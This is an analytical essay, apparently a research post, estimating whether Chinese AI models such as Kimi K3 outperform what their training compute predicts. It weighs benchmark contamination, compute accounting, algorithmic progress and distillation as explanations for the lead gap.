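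The 2% figure also applies to a model drawn at random from the leaderboard, which is full of amateur versions of a few base models. A large laboratory's best release has more money and skill behind it than most entries, so it should be above the line more often than one time in 50. The odds are higher still because people tend to ask whether a model is too good for its compute only after it has impressed them.

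### How much compute adds

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the boundary's accuracy comes from compute by comparing the boundary with a baseline that gives every model the same attainable score on a task, regardless of compute. They compared the two by calibration error, which is the average difference between the intended 98% and the actual share of models below the line, measured separately at different levels of compute.

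| Baseline | Error in the period used for fitting | Error in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One score per task, ignoring compute | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| S-curve in compute | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Knowing the compute removes less than 40% of the error on new models. One reason may be that most of the models have similar amounts of it. In the first period, the paper lists 436 models whose base model appears at least ten times, and 299 of them are built on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. In the last period, only 10 of the 1,115 such models have a base with more than 14 billion parameters. Predicting the same score for every model works fairly well when the models are similar. Knowing compute should help more across the full range from a laptop-sized model to GPT-5.

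Even the lower error, 2.2 points, is large for a detector. Only 2% of models should cross the line, so the error can't exceed 2 points when too few cross it. An average of 2.2 therefore means that at some levels of compute more than 4% of the newer models crossed the line. Small samples cause some of this error, since one more crossing among 50 models at the same level of compute changes the share by 2 points.

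The leaderboard's crowding also makes the curve's shape harder to estimate precisely. Only 26 base models appear ten or more times in any period, so thousands of scores give evidence about little more than two dozen values of compute.

### Testing for leaked questions

A model can also score above the line because it saw the test questions during training. Zhang and colleagues looked for this on AIME 2025, whose questions became available on 6 February 2025, so models released earlier can't have trained on them. For comparison they used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems that was public before any of the models came out. If models have seen those problems, the effect should be present both in models released before 6 February 2025 and in those released after.

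If scores on both tests are S-curves in compute, the logit of one score should be a straight-line function of the logit of the other. The test adds a term for the release date:

logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × late

Here "late" is 1 for a model released after the AIME questions and 0 for an earlier one. A positive γ means later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. The formula doesn't include compute, so it also works for models whose compute nobody has published.

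The test used 90 models, all with MATH-500 scores in the range where both groups had entries. The estimate of γ was positive, with a p-value of 0.15. If leaks and release date made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in seven. Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of leaked questions but conclude that modest effects are possible.

A clearly positive γ would also have been hard to interpret, because reasoning models became common around the same time and may have gained more on competition problems than on MATH-500, where strong models had little room to improve. The test also measures an average, so one laboratory could have trained on the AIME questions without noticeably changing the result for 90 models. An analyst could check how far that laboratory's model is from the fitted line, but would face the same problem of false alarms.

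### The missing closed models

Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary to leading models with published or estimated compute. Attainable scores clearly rose with compute on GPQA Diamond. They found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a practice version of AIME, so the baseline for leading models on those two tests barely changes with compute.

Few closed models can be included. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026, and it marks its figures for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as speculative. The boundary therefore describes what developers have achieved with open models. Zhang and colleagues warn that if some under-represented group of models consistently scores higher at the same compute, the true boundary is above their estimate. The closed American models may be such a group. If so, a Chinese model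 could score well above the published boundary without being more efficient than its American rivals.

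## 2026: Kimi K3 and the size of the Chinese excess

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories are "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, early assessments rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

K3 did not strictly contradict SemiAnalysis. Moonshot AI concedes in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, but the announcement makes that comparison for only one test, on speeding up code for AI chips. Still, a small company had come close to the leaders with far less compute, and people disagreed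 about how.

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, but that distillation is nowhere near the full explanation. He also doubts there is much to explain. He expects K3's practical performance to be somewhat worse than its benchmark scores, and after allowing for that, he thinks K3 is roughly what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot credits its engineering, which it says made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

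### How much compute K3 took

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the 6ND rule applies to its active parameters, the ones used for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, or sub-networks, per token. Mowshowitz multiplied 2.8 trillion by 16/896 and got about 50 billion active parameters. Eleven days after the announcement, Moonshot's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), gave 104 billion. The simple calculation is too low because some parts of the model, such as the attention layers, process every token. Using it to estimate K3's training compute would give about half the correct value.

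The other quantity is the number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K3 trained on the same number of tokens, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it trained on twice as many, it took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 6.8 times the first figure and 3.4 times the second. GPT-5 came out 11 months before K3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, it fell about fivefold in that time. So a model that only matched GPT-5 with K3's compute would have been close to the trend.

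K3 is probably better than GPT-5. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that puts K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 14 points on that index, a 3-point lead over GPT-5 would correspond to another factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in compute. That is a small positive excess, and doubling the assumed number of tokens would remove most or all of it.

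### What the 2.5-fold gain explains

Moonshot attributes the gain to two design changes, sparser use of experts, and better training and data recipes. The first design change is Kimi Delta Attention. In standard attention, a model compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, so the work grows in proportion to the length. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this method is less expressive, so K3 uses it in three of every four layers and standard attention in the fourth.

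The second change, Attention Residuals, alters how information moves through the model's 93 layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer receives a running total of what the earlier layers produced, while K3's layers can pick out the results of particular earlier blocks of layers. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is worth 1.25 times the compute. If the gains multiply, the other changes on Moonshot's list must together supply a factor of 2.

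Moonshot measured the factor of 2.5 against its own model from a year earlier. Ho and colleagues' median estimate for the whole field, up to 2023, is a 2.7-fold gain in pre-training efficiency each year, and later estimates that include post-training are higher. If Moonshot's claim is correct, the company kept pace with the field. American laboratories also improved their methods that year, so only the part of the 2.5 that exceeds their gain could explain an excess over a baseline for the same date.

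The claim does help separate the sources of K3's improvement over K2. If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, K3 used 3.25 times K2's training compute, and better methods multiply that by about 2.5, to 8.1 times in effective compute. The larger factor comes from training a bigger model. This supports Mowshowitz's reading and fits a Bank of America note, cited by Tom's Hardware (2026), concluding that large-scale pre-training combined with design work can still bring step changes for Chinese models despite their limited compute.

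### How many months behind

K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index lies exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that K3 was no surprise. But the trend line shows scores by date, without adjusting for compute. If earlier Chinese models already scored higher than their compute predicted, a new model on the same line does too, by the same margin.

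Other estimates of K3's delay differ by several months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) suggests 3 to 5 months, down from the previously debated 6 to 9. It notes that K3 ranked second on one combined benchmark index and third on another. Mowshowitz's median estimate for K3's overall ability is six months behind, with a minimum of four. He also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts K3 about eight months behind. Greenblatt thinks K3's pre-training is about halfway in quality between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but that K3 has some other advantages.

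Months are a rough unit here because a lab's progress comes in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Only the backward-looking gap can be measured now, and even that measurement depends on when each company released its models.

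The scores are also uncertain. In an edition of its index from before K3, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro 152.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.2, released in the same month, 144.6. Leading models gain about 15 points a year, so the gap of 7.4 points is about six months. Each score has a 90% interval several points wide. If the two errors are independent, the gap could be from 3 to 14 points, or roughly 3 to 11 months. In another comparison, of open-weight models with the best models of any kind, Epoch AI found an average gap of about 7 points but an average delay of only three months.

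### Public and private tests

The delay also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. Before K3's release, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle, 2026) used nine benchmarks with public questions and eight whose questions are wholly or partly secret.

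Ihle set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a delay of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such delays, the gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. When he counted only Chinese open models, the results since mid-2024 were almost the same.

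The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* (2026) reports Ihle's view that Chinese laboratories may do this unwittingly, and adds that a US government study published in May found a gap similar to the one on private tests.

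Several weaknesses in the data could make the private gap look too large. Some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models on outside companies' servers, where faults in the set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some questions from FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and the questions from ARC-AGI, another private benchmark, have passed through the laboratories' own servers. Both would raise the closed models' scores. The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones. But Ihle suspects that the gap is larger on real work than on private tests, because big closed laboratories learn from many paying customers and depend less on benchmark scores.

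The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, produced mixed evidence. It was about four months behind comparable Western models on a broad index, seven months behind on WeirdML, which Ihle runs, and a year behind on SimpleBench, a private test of common sense with trick questions. But it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two months old, on a test of office work that came out after GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2's developer can't have trained for it.

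SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in August, divides language model history into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview. In the current agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era, but this is based on only two halvings.

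On their composite of four agent benchmarks, K3 scores higher than Fable 5, which would make the delay zero. But SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable for daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model and partly to the tests, since a developer can build training tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark. Epoch AI later put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average delay over the past three years.

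### The lead that compute predicts

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reportedly estimates that the United States has 16 times China's compute and that this advantage implies a lead of about 13 months, but puts the observed lead at about 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation.

A simple formula reproduces the 13 months. Suppose that both countries' laboratories have equally good methods and that the leaders' effective compute (their training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows by a factor g each year. The lead is then the time the leaders need to multiply their effective compute by 16:

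lead in months = 12 × ln(16) / ln(g)

If growth is 12 times a year, the expected lead is 13.4 months, which is 6.9 months more than the observed 6.5. If growth is 30 times a year, the expected lead is 9.8 months and the excess falls to 3.3 months.

The right growth rate depends on how fast training compute grows and how fast algorithms improve. The Rosetta Stone study by Ho, Denain and colleagues implies a rough value for compute growth. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.30 of it from better methods. At the average slope, the remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing 4.5-fold each year. The table combines this figure with several published rates of algorithmic progress.

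| Rate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth of effective compute | Expected lead | Excess over 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2026 review, low end | 2 times | 9 times | 15.1 months | 8.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, median | 2.7 times | 12 times | 13.3 months | 6.8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 5.9 times | 27 times | 10.1 months | 3.6 months |
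| Epoch AI's 2026 review, central | 10 times | 45 times | 8.7 months | 2.2 months |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review, high end | 50 times | 225 times | 6.1 months | −0.4 months |

The excess is 13 months only if the rate of algorithmic progress is close to Ho and colleagues' median, which covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. With the newer central estimates, the excess is 2 to 4 months. At the high end of the newer estimates, there is no excess for distillation to explain.

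The factor of 16 is also open to question. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect single training runs. A laboratory that is short of chips can put most of them into one large run and leave few for other work. This is consistent with what happened at Moonshot, which trained the largest open model so far and then had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them. If the largest American runs used 8 times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones, the expected lead would be 10.0 months at growth of 12 times a year and 7.3 months at growth of 30 times. With a factor of 4, it would be 6.7 and 4.9 months.

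A laboratory's total compute still matters to some extent, because its other chips are used for the experiments that lead to better methods. But spending is a poor measure of training compute. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) compares K3's benchmark scores, which it puts at 95% of Fable 5's, with a forecast that Chinese technology companies will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres as American ones in 2026. A data centre paid for in 2026 can have contributed little to a model released that July, and much of the American spending will go to serving customers.

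The observed lead of 6.5 months falls between Ihle's two ranges, so the choice of tests changes the excess about as much as the growth rate does.

| Observed lead | Excess if compute predicts 13.4 months | Excess if compute predicts 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, 4 to 6 months | 7.4 to 9.4 months | 3.8 to 5.8 months |
| Institute for Progress, 6.5 months | 6.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Private tests, 8 to 10 months | 3.4 to 5.4 months | −0.2 to 1.8 months |

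In the bottom right cell, which uses private tests and a growth rate of 30, Chinese models perform about as well as their compute predicts. With public tests and a growth rate of 12, they are most of a year ahead of that prediction.

### Can an excess show its cause?

Suppose that an excess remains after all these corrections. It is a single number, and several causes add up to it:

excess = better methods + learning from rivals' models + uncounted compute + longer answers + training for the tests + error in the baseline

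Each term can be converted to months. A cause that multiplies effective compute by a factor f is worth 12 × ln(f) / ln(g) months. As reported, the Institute for Progress attributes the whole sum to learning from rivals' models, which would be correct only if the other terms were zero or cancelled out.

Modest values for two of the other factors would leave much less for distillation to explain. In the table row where effective compute grows 27-fold a year, the excess is 3.6 months. If Chinese laboratories had 1.5 times the compute that outsiders counted, that would account for 1.5 months. An improvement in method worth 1.25 times the compute, which Chen and colleagues report for Attention Residuals, would account for another 0.8 months if American laboratories had nothing equivalent. That would leave 1.3 months for distillation and everything else.

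Chinese companies probably use some compute that goes uncounted. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes China's supply of chips for frontier models as a mix of Huawei chips, legally imported lower-grade Nvidia chips, and smuggled Nvidia chips, which are hard to count. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel points out that Chinese companies can also easily rent chips outside China. A count of chips inside the country would miss these, even though renting them breaks no rules.

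Outsiders can narrow this term down for an open model like K3 because they can count the parameters in its published weights. Any large amount of hidden pre-training compute could then only have gone into more training tokens. To hide a factor of 4, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on four times as many tokens as people assume. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights how many tokens Moonshot used or how much reinforcement learning followed.

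Longer answers could explain more of the excess than any of these. Moonshot ran all of its K3 tests at the highest effort setting, and Mowshowitz thinks K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol do on similar tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, found that K3 costs nearly as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol ($0.94 against $1.04), although Moonshot charges less per token. The Hindustan Times article on GLM-5.2 cites a study by Du Zheng and co-authors in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for about the same result. By the rough conversion that Ord cites, that is equivalent to about 8 times the training compute, while the whole excess in the Institute for Progress estimate is equivalent to about 4 times. One pair of models is weak evidence about the rest, but anyone who compares leads without accounting for token counts could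 mistake extra inference for distillation.

If an employee had taken a training recipe from an American laboratory to a Chinese one, the Chinese laboratory's models would rise above the baseline by as much as if it had developed the recipe itself. Only evidence about where the recipe came from could distinguish the two cases. For K3, part of that evidence is public. Moonshot tested Kimi Delta Attention in smaller models, called Kimi Linear, and described the design in a paper. Other laboratories can test Moonshot's explanation without relying on K3's benchmark scores by training small models with and without each part of the design and measuring the gain.

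Distillation might leave a model weaker in some skills than others. Some users found K3 strangely weak at finding security flaws, although it is strong at programming. One of them suggested to Mowshowitz's readers that this may be because American models refuse many requests about hacking, so a model that learns from their answers would learn little about it. Moonshot may instead have left security tasks out of its training data, as another user suspects the developer of GLM-5.2 did. The weakness is also in doubt, because a different tester found K3 about as good as GPT-5.5 on a private security benchmark.

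Evidence that a model was distilled would not show whose model was the teacher. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, covering general, agent and programming tasks at three effort levels each, and then distilled them into K3. Distilling one's own models is ordinary practice, so showing that a company copied a rival takes evidence about the rival's outputs, such as records of the accounts that requested them.

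Some people have nevertheless taken it as a sign of copying that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier despite scarce compute. The Institute for Progress attributes the whole difference to distillation. Anthropic similarly argues in a policy essay that a lack of compute limits Chinese laboratories, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by large-scale "distillation attacks". It does not say there how much each contributed. Anthropic sells the models it accuses others of copying, and it also argues for tighter controls.

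The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September cited copying to explain DeepSeek's low reported training cost, rather than inferring copying from the cost. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of two specific acts, distilling an Anthropic model and acquiring restricted servers. Account logs and sales records could confirm or refute those accusations whether K3 scored above or below its compute baseline.
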